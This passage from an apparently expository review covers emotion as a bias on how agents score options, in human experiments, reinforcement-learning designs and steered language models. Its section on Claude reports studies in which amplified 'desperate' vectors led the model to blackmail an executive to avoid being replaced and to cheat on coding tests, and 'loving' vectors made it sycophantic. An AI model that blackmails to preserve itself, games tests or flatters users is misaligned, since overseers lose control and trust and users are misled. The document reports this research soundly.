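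Pruning cost the 140-pence group nothing, because they always had an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss. It cost the other two groups money, especially the 70-pence group. Yet the researchers found no sign that these groups pruned less, and they concluded that pruning is a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort. They compared it to pigeons pecking a light that predicts food, even when every peck cancels the food. The conclusion is plausible, but with only 15 or 16 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in pruning.

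A large loss didn't always end the search. People in the 70-pence group often accepted one early in a short sequence but avoided it deeper in a longer sequence. The model reproduced this pattern with fixed stopping probabilities, because the loss and the win that follows it count for less the later they come in a plan.

A different Pavlovian effect appeared when people were in box 6. Moving from there to box 1 cost 20 pence but allowed a win of 140 pence on the next move, so it was worthwhile unless only one move was left. With one move left, going to box 3 would have won 20 pence, but people still went to box 1 about 40% of the time. Box 1 had usually led to something good, and the researchers had to add its attraction to the model separately, much as Guitart-Masip and colleagues added $\pi V$.

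These results supply a mechanism that Ransom said Evans lacked. People stop searching a branch when they reach a large loss, so they don't have to examine the rest of it to decide whether it is relevant. But the results don't show that people prune *well*, which Evans also needed. They also don't show that a feeling causes the pruning, since a rule such as "stop at any large loss" would have the same effect.

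The best hint of a link with emotion is that healthy volunteers with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses, though none had more than mild symptoms. The researchers had also expected people high in neuroticism to prune more, but found no such correlation. They theorize that the brain chemical serotonin supports pruning, so people at risk of depression should prune too much and people who are currently depressed should prune too little. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022) couldn't test the part about serotonin because it didn't measure brain chemistry.

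### When a good mood makes rewards seem larger

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, tested whether mood changes the brain's reward signal. An engineer can keep an artificial agent's reward separate from its mood, but an animal's brain has to produce its own reward signal, so mood could affect it.

In one experiment, 56 participants learned which of three slot machines paid 25 cents most often. They then watched a wheel of fortune spin for 42 seconds, and half of them won $7 while the other half lost $7. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' average mood rating rose by 0.38 and the losers' fell by 0.97. All the participants then played three new machines with the same chances of paying out as the first three. In a final test, they chose between old and new machines that were equally likely to pay out.

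The wheel affected the choices of people whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods. Those who had won preferred the machines they had met after the win, and those who had lost preferred the machines from before the loss. People with more stable moods showed no such preference. The result appeared in two separate groups, of 30 and 26 people, but only just reached statistical significance in each.

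The wheel didn't detectably change people's estimates of how often each machine paid. Eldar and Niv therefore think mood changed how good 25 cents seemed. In the experiments on fear and risk, by contrast, people gave different estimates of how likely things were.

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, give a simple version of the model. The agent updates its expected value $v$ and its mood $m$ after each reward:

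$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r + f m - v)$$

$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,\big((r - v) - m\big)$$

Both updates use the values from before the trial. Mood is a running average of recent surprises, and $f$ sets how much mood adds to each reward. I use the same learning rate, $\eta$, for both updates to keep the numbers simple.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, $f$ is 1, and an agent in a neutral mood expects a reward of 6 but receives 10 every time.

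| Trial | Expected value before | Mood before | What 10 seems like | Expected value after | Mood after | Expected value after, without mood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 9.5 |

By the second trial, the agent with a mood correctly expects a reward of 10, while the agent without a mood still expects 9. The first agent's good mood then raises its expectation to 11. Because the reward stays at 10, its mood has fallen to −0.5 by the end of the fifth trial.

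These swings shrink and die out when $f$ is 1, but when $f$ is 3 they continue indefinitely, with the expected value cycling through 6, 8, 12, 14, 12 and 8. Eldar and Niv found similar cycles in simulations of their model, in which mood multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. They suggest that this feedback could contribute to conditions such as bipolar disorder.

The evidence for this suggestion is limited. The estimated effect of mood on reward correlated at 0.30 with unstable mood, so it accounts for only about 9% of the differences between people. The wheel also changed people's moods just once, whereas the cycles depend on many changes in a row. And Eldar and Niv accept that an unexpected win might change how later rewards seem directly, rather than through its effect on mood.

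There is better evidence for the first half of the loop, in which surprises affect mood. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment, repeated with 18,420 people on their phones, in which happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether they were doing better than expected. In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (2018), people's moods were better during periods when they received more positive feedback on their answers. Mood can also change during an experiment for other reasons, such as boredom, so the models in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) include a steady drift over time as well as the fading effects of recent feedback and expectations.

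In *What is in the feedback?* (2015), people whom the experimenters had made sad learned no worse than people in a happy or neutral mood. This fits the model, in which a constant mood adds the same amount to every outcome and so doesn't change which option looks best. The model predicts a bias mainly when someone compares options they encountered in different moods, as Eldar and Niv's participants did in the final test.

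### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is useful because rewards from different sources often rise or fall together. After heavy rain, all the trees in a valley may bear more fruit, so an animal that finds extra fruit on one tree should expect more on the others.

Suppose an animal expects 6 pieces of fruit from each of three trees, but rain has increased the number to 10. With the same settings as before, an animal without a mood raises its estimate to 8 for each tree it visits. An animal with a mood raises its estimate to 8 for the first tree, 9 for the second and 9.5 for the third, because its mood improves along the way. Mood helps the animal adjust faster to the effect of the rain without having to represent rain.

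If only the first tree has improved, the same mood makes the animal overestimate the others. It raises its estimate for the second tree to 7 and for the third to 6.5, although both still have 6 pieces. People make similar mistakes when a feeling from one source affects their judgement of something else. On this theory, such mistakes come from a shortcut that works when rewards change together.

Mood can also help when changes continue in the same direction. If fruit becomes more plentiful every day in spring, an animal that learns from each tree separately will always be behind, and a good mood helps it catch up. Eldar and colleagues call this *momentum*.

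According to the theory, an agent can stay in a low mood because it is too optimistic. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 10 or 0, and the agent learns from good surprises at a rate of 0.2 but from bad ones at only 0.1. Its expectation settles at about 6.7, where the upward and downward corrections balance. The true average is 5, so the agent is disappointed by about 1.7 on average, which keeps its mood low. Eldar and colleagues suggest that slow learning from bad outcomes could contribute to depression in this way.

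They also argue that moods are so common and affect people so much that they must have given our ancestors an advantage. This is weak evidence for their theory, because moods could be common for another reason or have some other use. A better test would vary how closely the rewards in an environment are related and check whether moods influence people more when the rewards rise and fall together.

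Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed a related theory in 2022, in which mood is a running total of *advantage*, with older contributions gradually fading. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent could expect on average in that situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action can bring a pleasant surprise and still have a negative advantage, meaning that it turned out worse than the average of the available actions. Suppose someone picks one of two slot machines at random, expecting about $3, and wins $5. Then she learns that the other machine would have paid $20. The average of the two is $12.50, so her choice was $7.50 worse than average, and her mood may fall although she won more than she expected. On this theory, mood reflects how well the agent is choosing more than whether the world is getting better, and the agent can use it to change its behaviour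 faster.

### Feeling as confidence in a model

In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Casper Hesp and colleagues propose that valence tracks how well an agent's *action model* is doing, which is the model it uses to decide what to do. When the model does better than expected, the agent feels good in the functional sense and relies on the model more. When it does worse, the agent relies on it less.

In the selection rule from the foraging example, this changes $\beta$, which sets how closely the agent follows its scores. If two options score 4 and 3, an agent picks the better one about 95% of the time with $\beta$ at 3, but only about 62% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so this emotion biases how the agent uses its evaluation without changing the evaluation itself.

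Hesp and his colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. The animal had to learn which arm was better, and then the better arm switched. Lower confidence helps after the switch. An agent that still chooses the arm it first learned to prefer 95% of the time rarely finds out that the other is now better, while one that chooses it 62% of the time soon does. The simulation shows that such an agent can work, but not that feelings in people or animals track the success of their models.

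An agent might also score beliefs this way, since the candidates it evaluates can be models of the world as well as actions. If it is unsure which of two models is right, it could use their past success to decide how much to trust each. A feeling that summarised this success would save the agent from rechecking every old prediction, but the feeling would be a poor guide if the success had been luck or the world had changed.

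### Thoughts that feel good

An agent's beliefs could also get better scores because of what they *say*. A shopkeeper who wants her shop to survive may find the belief that it will survive more attractive than the evidence justifies. One way to represent this is

$$\text{score(belief)} = \ln P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{belief}) + w \times \text{how good it feels}$$

Suppose her accounts are three times as likely if the shop is failing as if it is doing well. This gives the bad news a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the good news feels better by 2 units, she believes the bad news when $w$ is 0.5 and the good news when $w$ is 0.6. If the accounts were 20 times as likely under the bad news, $w$ would have to be more than about 1.5 for her to believe the good news.

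People don't usually let their wishes override plain evidence. A shopkeeper doesn't see banknotes that aren't there, however much she wants a full till. An agent that did would quickly get into trouble, so wishes probably have little direct effect on beliefs when the evidence is plain.

But she can choose what to look at and think about. On one account of *motivated reasoning*, as thoughts come up, people keep the ones that feel good and drop the ones that feel bad. Someone is therefore more likely to keep looking for ways to save the shop, which is a pleasant goal, than for reasons it will fail, which requires keeping an unpleasant outcome in mind.

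This can bias her conclusion even if she judges each argument fairly. Suppose each hopeful thought leads to another 90% of the time, while each discouraging thought leads to another only 50% of the time. A run of hopeful thoughts will then contain 10 thoughts on average, and a run of discouraging ones only two. If one thought in five contains a good argument, she will find on average about two good arguments for optimism in each hopeful run and fewer than one for pessimism in each discouraging run.

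The pruning experiment supports part of this account, since people stopped thinking through a plan when it reached a large loss. But they were deciding what to do, not what to believe, and symbols on the screen reminded them of the wins and losses available from each box. Motivated reasoning usually concerns questions where the evidence is incomplete and the person has to look for more.

Anxiety is the most obvious difficulty for the account that people simply drop thoughts that feel bad. A parent whose child is late may imagine one accident after another, even though each thought is horrible. A defender of the account can say that anxiety holds attention involuntarily, as an itch does. This seems right, but it means a bad feeling can either end a line of thought or keep it going. Unless the account predicts in advance which will happen, it can explain any result.

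What the person finds unpleasant also matters. An engineer who would be humiliated if her bridge failed may enjoy finding a flaw in time, so her feelings will make her look harder for flaws. A habit of checking can have the same effect. Some biased reasoning may not involve feelings at all, because people may find it easier to remember facts that fit what they already believe. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the evidence and people's initial belief the same while changing which conclusion they want to be true.

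### What artificial learners could gain

Engineers had been adding emotions to reinforcement learning agents since the late 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* covers 52 papers on this work and describes two main uses for engineers. Emotions might help an agent learn more efficiently, and they might help people understand a robot or feel more engaged with it. These uses need different tests, because a robot that looks frightened at the right moment can be useful to the people around it without learning any faster.

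The survey distinguishes emotions that depend on the agent's needs, such as the need for energy, from emotions that depend on its history and model of the world, such as curiosity. A curious agent can find something interesting in any environment, while a hungry agent can only get a reward for eating where there is food.

In most of these designs, the program calculates the emotion from quantities the agent already has, such as its values and prediction errors, so the emotion adds no new information about the world. It can help only by improving how the agent uses the information it has, for example by keeping a record of a recent run of surprises or changing how much the agent explores.

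Whether a mood helps depends on what the designer compares it with. In the example of the constant reward, the agent with a mood had estimates of 8, 10 and 11 over three trials, while the agent without one had 8, 9 and 9.5. The mood seems to help at first, but if the agent without a mood has a learning rate of 0.75 instead of 0.5, its estimates are 9, 9.75 and about 9.9. After three trials it is closer to the true reward than either of the others, and it doesn't overshoot.

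A higher learning rate also has a drawback, because the agent reacts more to random variation. A fair comparison would therefore give the emotional and ordinary agents their own best settings and test both in several environments, including some where rewards change together, so mood should help, and some where they don't. If the emotional agent beats only a badly tuned ordinary one, we can't conclude that emotion was responsible.

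The comparison should also include ordinary methods that serve the same purpose as mood. If mood helps because it carries information from one tree to the next, the comparison should include an agent that directly estimates the general abundance of fruit. That agent would need to do more calculation and to know which trees belong together. Mood would be worth having if it got close to the same result with less work, as we would expect from the argument from limited time and attention.

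According to the survey, work on emotional learning agents also falls between machine learning and the study of artificial emotions, and there was previously no framework for comparing the models. A researcher testing a theory of emotion may be satisfied when an agent shows recognisable fear, while one who wants a better learner needs evidence that the fear improves the agent's results.

In 2007, Joost Broekens, a co-author of the survey, showed that an agent given emotional feedback by a person learned a simple grid task faster than a baseline agent. The survey mostly leaves out such work because the emotion belonged to the human teacher. The person may have noticed things the agent hadn't, so the feedback could give the agent new information that an emotion it calculated for itself would not.

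## 2021 to 2026: emotional scoring in designed agents and language models

Most agents that learn from reward try to maximize it. Gros designed an agent that instead tries to have the right mixture of experiences. It has to divide its time among several games, such as chess and Go, and perhaps a chat room. An ordinary game program plays the games, while the agent uses emotions to choose what to do next.

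### Matching experience to character

When the agent finishes a game, it classifies the game as satisfying, challenging or boring. This is easy to automate because programs such as AlphaZero estimate their chance of winning as they play. A game could count as boring if that chance stayed above 70% throughout, or as challenging if it fell dangerously low at any point. Winning counts towards satisfaction. These rules don't refer to chess pieces or Go stones, so they work for any similar game. This is why Gros calls emotions *abstract* evaluation criteria. He points out that people, too, can be frustrated by things as different as playing the violin badly and getting a speeding ticket.

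For each activity $\alpha$, the agent records the proportion of times, $p_i^\alpha$, that it produced emotion $i$. If the agent chooses each activity with probability $q_\alpha$, its overall experience is

$$E_i = \sum_\alpha q_\alpha\, p_i^\alpha$$

The agent also has a *character*, which is a fixed set of target proportions $P_i$. It adjusts the probabilities $q_\alpha$ to bring its experience as close as possible to its character. To do this, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are:

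$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{E_i}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring | $D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Only chess | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.16 |
| Only Go | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Half chess, half Go | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |

This agent plays chess and Go equally often. Neither game is its favourite, because what it scores is the mixture.

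Over a short period, luck can upset the mixture. Suppose the agent meets a series of weak opponents, and only three of its last ten games were satisfying, one was challenging and six were boring. Gros defines an *emotional drive* as the gap between the target and the recent proportion:

$$M_i = P_i - p_i(\text{recent})$$

The drives are 0.2 for satisfaction, 0.2 for challenge and −0.4 for boredom. Gros suggests that the agent could pick an activity that corrects the largest gaps. One simple way is to score each activity by $\sum_i M_i\, p_i^\alpha$, which gives 0.02 for chess and 0.14 for Go, so the agent plays Go.

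That sum has the same form as the basic formula of the evaluation-bias view. The features are how satisfying, challenging and boring an activity usually is, and their weights depend on the agent's recent history. The drives are therefore the part of the design most like a lasting emotional state, while satisfaction and boredom are only labels for finished games.

An agent can also earn credits for winning. Gros considers giving credits more weight when they come from an activity that suits the agent's character, so a credit from Go would count slightly more than one from chess for an agent better suited to Go. Alternatively, the desire for credits could be another emotion with its own target.

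Because the design has no valence, the agent can behave oddly. If it becomes so good that 90% of its games are satisfying, it will start to avoid them, because its target is 50%. If it is rarely bored, it will look for boredom. Gros says that a boring game could also count as relaxing, which makes the second case easier to accept. But few people try to be satisfied less often. The model explains why people want variety better than it explains what fear does.

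Gros also predicts that more intelligent agents will need a finer range of emotions because they have more kinds of options to weigh, and that this will make advanced AI harder to control. His own example casts some doubt on the first prediction, because the three criteria already apply to many games and an agent that learns a new game doesn't need a fourth criterion.

### From a situation to a stored episode

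Gros's agent chooses between whole activities, while the agent in Borotschnig's architecture chooses its next movement. In his main example, the agent is moving through a crowd and needs both company and independence. Its current needs and its memories of similar situations each produce affect, such as valence and arousal, and *hints*, which are numbers for how strongly they favour broad policies such as seeking, avoiding, exploring or resting.

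1. The agent observes its surroundings and assigns them to a category, such as "moderately crowded". It also notes details, such as the direction of the nearest crowd.
2. It compares its needs with their targets. The gaps produce drives, affect and a first set of hints.
3. It finds the stored episodes whose categories are most similar and averages their affect and hints. The part of the agent that makes decisions receives only the averages, so it gets a hunch without a recollection.
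4. It combines the affect from needs and memory, derives a third set of hints from the result, and adds up all the hints to get a probability for each policy.
5. It scores each possible movement by how well it would carry out each policy.
6. It makes the movement with the highest score, or picks one at random with a preference for high scores.
7. It assesses its needs again and rates the outcome from −1 for failure to 1 for success.
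8. It stores the category, the affect before and after, the hints and the rating as a new episode.

The total hint for policy $\pi$ is a weighted sum:

$$h(\pi) = \alpha_n h_{\text{need}}(\pi) + \alpha_m h_{\text{memory}}(\pi) + \alpha_a h_{\text{affect}}(\pi)$$

The agent turns these totals into probabilities and uses the probabilities to score each movement $u$:

$$q(\pi) = \frac{\exp(h(\pi)/\tau)}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp(h(\pi')/\tau)} \qquad\qquad s(u) = \sum_\pi q(\pi)\, s_\pi(u)$$

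Here $s_\pi(u)$ measures how well movement $u$ carries out policy $\pi$. The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of $\beta$ in the selection rule from the foraging example. Arousal lowers $\tau$, which makes the agent more decisive.

Suppose the only policies are approach, with a total hint of 1.0, and withdrawal, with 0.6. At a temperature of 1, approach has a probability of 0.60. If a bad memory adds 0.8 to withdrawal, the probability of approach falls to 0.40. If high arousal then halves the temperature, that probability falls to 0.31.

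Suppose a step forward scores 1 under the approach policy and 0 under the withdrawal policy, and a step back scores the reverse. Standing still scores 0.5 under approach and 0.7 under withdrawal.

| | Probability of approach | Step forward | Stand still | Step back | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bad memory | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 | Forward |
| Bad memory | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Still |
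| Bad memory, high arousal | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.69 | Back |

Arousal doesn't change the hints, but here it makes the difference between standing still and backing away.

### How a bad memory favours withdrawal

In the simplest version of the architecture, the 0.8 can't come from the remembered hints. The memory hint is

$$h_{\text{memory}}(\pi) = \sum_j w_j\, \text{success}_j\, h_j(\pi)$$

where $h_j$ are the hints stored with episode $j$ and $w_j$ is that episode's share of the average. A failure therefore turns the old hints negative. Suppose the agent remembers one episode with the same hints as now, 1.0 for approach and 0.6 for withdrawal, and rated it −0.8. With all the $\alpha$ weights at 1, the memory takes 0.8 off approach, but it also takes 0.48 off withdrawal. The totals are then 0.2 and 0.12, so approach still has a probability of 0.52. Even a rating of −1 would only bring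 it down to 0.50.

The agent in this example lowers its hint for withdrawal, although it never tried withdrawing, because it stores the hints for every policy but not which policy it followed. Borotschnig mentions storing the chosen policy as a way to assign credit more strictly. This would subtract 0.8 from approach alone. The probability of approach would then be 0.40, the same as if 0.8 had been added to withdrawal, because only the difference matters when there are two policies.

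In the other route, the unpleasant affect stored with the episode becomes part of the agent's present affect, which can directly produce a hint for withdrawal. An agent with this design can remember a failure without learning what to do instead, and it needs something like fear to prompt a different action.

### Scores without predictions

The loop scores every policy before it selects a movement, so emotion clearly changes the scores. But the agent never predicts what a policy would lead to, so its hints are closer to Frijda's action tendencies, or to the fixed penalty on being in the open, than to a fear that doubles the weight of a predicted loss.

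This makes the agent less sensitive to changes in the stakes. Borotschnig's agent responds to extra food in the open field only if the food changes the category of the situation or the needs the agent assesses there. If the agent has just eaten its fill, its need for energy no longer favours the field, but its memories of successful meals still do, because it rated their success when it was hungry.

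Those ratings do contain information about outcomes, much as a somatic marker does. A hint doesn't dictate the action, because a strong enough need can outweigh a bad memory. The agent is best described as having competing action tendencies that experience strengthens or weakens. Borotschnig suggests that an engineer could add the agent's scores to those of a planner that looks ahead. Emotion would then bias a comparison that includes predicted outcomes.

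The agent is also limited in what it can learn. It can learn when to flee, but the designer decides in advance what fleeing means, such as moving towards a presumably safe region.

### Designs without a comparison

Neither design has yet shown that emotion makes an agent perform better. Gros writes that detailed tests of his model still have to be developed. He sketches an experiment in which people divide their time among several tasks, and researchers check whether the division matches an earlier assessment of their character. This would test whether people work like the model, but not whether an artificial agent benefits from working that way.

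Borotschnig presents his controller as proof that a simple architecture can have emotion-like control without several features that theories link to consciousness. In the main text of his article, he reports no comparison with an agent that lacks emotion.

An experimenter could easily set up such a comparison by setting $\alpha_a$ to zero and keeping the temperature constant. The agent would still have its needs and memories, but affect would no longer influence its choices. It might perform just as well. If affect is a weighted sum of signals from needs and memory, and the hints from affect are weighted sums too, a programmer could calculate the same hints directly from those signals without computing affect.

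Two things would be harder to replace in this way. One is the effect of arousal on the temperature. The other is an optional mood, which Borotschnig calculates as a running average of affect:

$$\bar z_t = \gamma\, \bar z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, z_t$$

He keeps $\gamma$ between 0.9 and 0.99, so the influence of a single moment halves after about 7 steps at 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. A mood could help when danger tends to persist, but a running average of the danger itself could also help.

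EG-MRSI, an untested 2025 proposal, would give emotion a larger role by letting an emotion signal guide how an agent modifies itself. Such an agent would face the same problems as one that evolves its own strategies, and it might also raise the signal by rewriting the part of itself that calculates it.

### Frightening a language model

Language models learn to predict text, much of it by or about people with emotions. Their designers don't have to write rules for fear the way Borotschnig did, but researchers can still change how emotionally a model behaves and see whether its choices change too.

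Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this in two ways. Norbert Schwarz, who had helped develop the feelings-as-information theory, was one of the researchers. The first method was to tell the model in the prompt to pretend that it felt an emotion, usually with some examples. The second was to change the model's internal activity while it worked. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers used emotionally labelled text to find a direction $v$ that corresponds to an emotion, and added it to $h$ at certain layers:

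$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the change. Most of the results on emotion come from Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

In one task, the model chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $10. Without any added emotion, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. A prompt to be angry made it gamble more, even when the gamble's expected value was lower than the certain amount.

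Adding a vector had smaller effects. The model still gambled more as the gamble improved, but fear made it more cautious. By the earlier test, which changes the stakes while keeping the emotion the same, the vector acted like a bias, while the prompt acted like a command or a bias too strong for any of the gambles to overcome.

Fear and sadness had these effects in other tasks:

| Choice | Effect expected from research on people | Effect of prompt | Effect of vector |
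| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept an even chance of a gain or a loss | Fear makes losses count more | Rejects every gamble | Wants an extra gain before risking any loss |
| Bet on known or unknown odds | Sadness reduces the preference for known odds | Preference grows modestly | Preference shrinks, mostly at high stakes |

In the fairness and punishment tasks, the model turned down more unfair offers when sad or disgusted, gave away more money when sad, and punished wrongdoers more harshly when angry. Neither sadness nor anger reliably changed its use of stereotypes. The anger vector made the model give more help to people on welfare, whereas angry people give less. The researchers suggest that this vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage.

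Even without emotion, the model's answers differed from people's. Its selling price for an object was lower than its buying price, while people usually show the opposite pattern. The compensation it required for a delay also fell as the delay got longer. So if emotion shifts the model's answers in the same direction as people's, that doesn't mean the model makes the decision as a person would.

### Which part of the score changed?

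Tak and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the model's evaluation fear had changed. In their model of choice, the sure amount $S$ that seems as good as a chance $p$ of winning $G$ satisfies

$$S^\rho = w(p)\, G^\rho \qquad\text{with}\qquad w(p) = \exp[-b\,(-\ln p)^a]$$

The exponent $\rho$ describes how the value of money grows with the amount, and $w(p)$ is the weight given to the probability. When $\rho$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1, the choice model uses expected value. Fear lowered $\rho$ with both methods, and under the fear prompt even a high probability of winning got little weight.

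These estimates look like evidence of two separate effects, but a single cause can produce both. Solving the equation for $S$ gives

$$S = G\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{b}{\rho}\,(-\ln p)^a\right]$$

so the sure amount depends only on the ratio $b/\rho$. Take an even chance of $100, with $a$ at 1. It is worth a certain $50 when $b$ and $\rho$ are both 1. Doubling $b$ lowers this to $25, and so does halving $\rho$. As with the stressed bees, the choices alone can't tell an experimenter whether the agent has become more pessimistic about winning or cares less about larger wins.

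Fear could also have made the model worse at choosing. Tak and colleagues tested whether its choices were consistent, for example whether it preferred A to C after preferring A to B and B to C. Both methods reduced consistency, and stronger emotion reduced it more. A less consistent model will make some unusual choices even if its preferences stay the same. But the drop was modest, and inconsistency alone wouldn't explain why fear and anger had opposite effects on its gambling.

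### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral text.

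The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector became more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of a safe 1,000.

To measure the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

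A correlation could mean only that the model associates pleasant activities with pleasant words, so the researchers added emotion vectors while the model read about half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously tied with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect closely followed the emotion's original correlation with the model's preferences.

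This is the study's most direct evidence of emotional scoring. The emotion was attached to particular options, as a somatic marker is, so it could change which one the model chose. But the vector might have changed the model's interpretation of what an activity involved, rather than how highly it rated the same activity.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues then added the vectors while Claude was working on longer tasks. In one test, Claude played an email assistant called Alex and learned that a new system would soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. The researchers measured how often it blackmailed Kyle. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the situation as a test.

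| Change to the model | Rate of blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

These changes were small, at 5% of the typical size of the model's internal activity. In the preference experiment, the researchers had used 50%.

Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion was pleasant didn't determine its effect. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. A little anger raised the blackmail rate, but a lot lowered it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Counting only blackmail would therefore miss the angriest version's bad behavior.

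In another test, Claude had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly reduced to about 70% with it strongly increased. Cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as "calm" increased.

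Making Claude calmer didn't make it safer in every respect. Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. For example, the unmodified model politely disagreed with a user who believed that his paintings predicted the future, while the more "loving" one encouraged the belief. Reducing these emotions made the model less agreeable but also harsher.

The vectors also mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, unlike a lasting state such as fear, and they work the same way for any character in the text. The "desperate" vector became very active when Claude read Kyle's plea to keep his affair private, so it represented Kyle's desperation at that moment. The researchers looked for a signal that stayed with one character throughout but didn't find a convincing one. The model can look back at earlier text to recover how a character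 felt, so it may not need to keep the emotion active. By adding a vector at every step, the researchers made an emotion persist when it normally wouldn't.

### A changed score or an imitation?

A language model could act afraid because fear has changed how it scores its options, or because it is copying how frightened people write and behave. When the emotion comes from a prompt, the copying is often explicit. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, a model had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. When the prompt told it to be angry, it considered how an angry person would answer and said it was indifferent. With an anger vector instead of the prompt, it reasoned that $30 was obviously better and chose it.

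But its written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it decides. With no emotion added, it concluded that it should say "Indifferent" but then chose the $30. So what a model writes isn't enough to tell whether its scores have changed.

Sofroniew and colleagues' coding test rules out the simplest form of imitation, in which only the writing style changes. In one task, Claude cheated 30% of the time normally and 100% of the time when the researchers increased "desperate", yet its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. Reducing "calm" also led it to cheat every time, but then it wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

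A deeper kind of imitation could explain both results. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a short account of the research, says that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits. The vectors came from stories, so adding the "desperate" vector may make Claude continue the story of a desperate character. Desperate characters cheat, and some also hide how they feel.

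The two explanations can both be right. A model that imitates a frightened person by giving danger more weight in every choice has biased scores, even though it learned them from human writing. But the explanations predict different results when the options are unfamiliar. A researcher could invent symbols, let the model learn during a conversation what it gains or loses by choosing each one, and then add fear. If fear gives losses more weight, the model should avoid symbols with large losses, even though there are no stories about people choosing between them. If the model is only copying familiar behaviour, fear should have a smaller or less consistent effect on these choices.

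Changing the stakes would also help. Tak and colleagues did this with gambles, and the model with a fear vector still responded to expected value. In the blackmail test, a researcher could vary the chance that the threat would work. If a desperate model compares its options, it should blackmail less when blackmail is unlikely to save it. This test isn't decisive on its own, because a model that imitates desperate people well may have learned that they also respond to their chances of success.

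A researcher can also look for the scores inside the model. If some part of its internal activity reliably tracks how good each option seems, adding an emotion should change that activity before the model chooses, and reversing the change should restore the original choice. This test is much easier to run in a language model than in an animal, because researchers can read and alter every number in the model. The results would still describe only the model, and the Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains.

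## 2020 to 2026: whether an agent with emotional scoring feels anything

An engineer could build a robot that forages like the frightened animal in the first example, with a variable called "fear" that doubles the weight the robot gives to danger. Does the way the robot scores its options show that it feels fear? And does it matter morally how people treat the robot?

An observation is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely in an agent that feels than in one that doesn't. The engineer's code fully explains why the robot heads for cover, so this behavior isn't evidence that it feels afraid. Any argument that it does has to rely on a theory about which mechanisms produce feelings.

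Such theories usually distinguish two kinds of consciousness. Information is *access conscious* if the agent can use it widely, for example to reason, report and control its actions. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. A felt emotion is phenomenally conscious, and most of the moral question depends on phenomenal consciousness.

### From moral standing to design constraints

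In *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of his article on the controller that moves through a crowd, Borotschnig (2025) argued that an agent has moral standing only if it is aware of its own emotional states. In his view, neither representing emotions nor being conscious is enough by itself. He then proposed a minimum level of complexity for such awareness and argued that his controller fell below it.

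Being aware of an emotion, as this condition requires, can mean simply feeling it or representing oneself as having it. A dog in pain meets the condition in the first sense. It might not in the second, but few people would conclude that its pain therefore doesn't matter.

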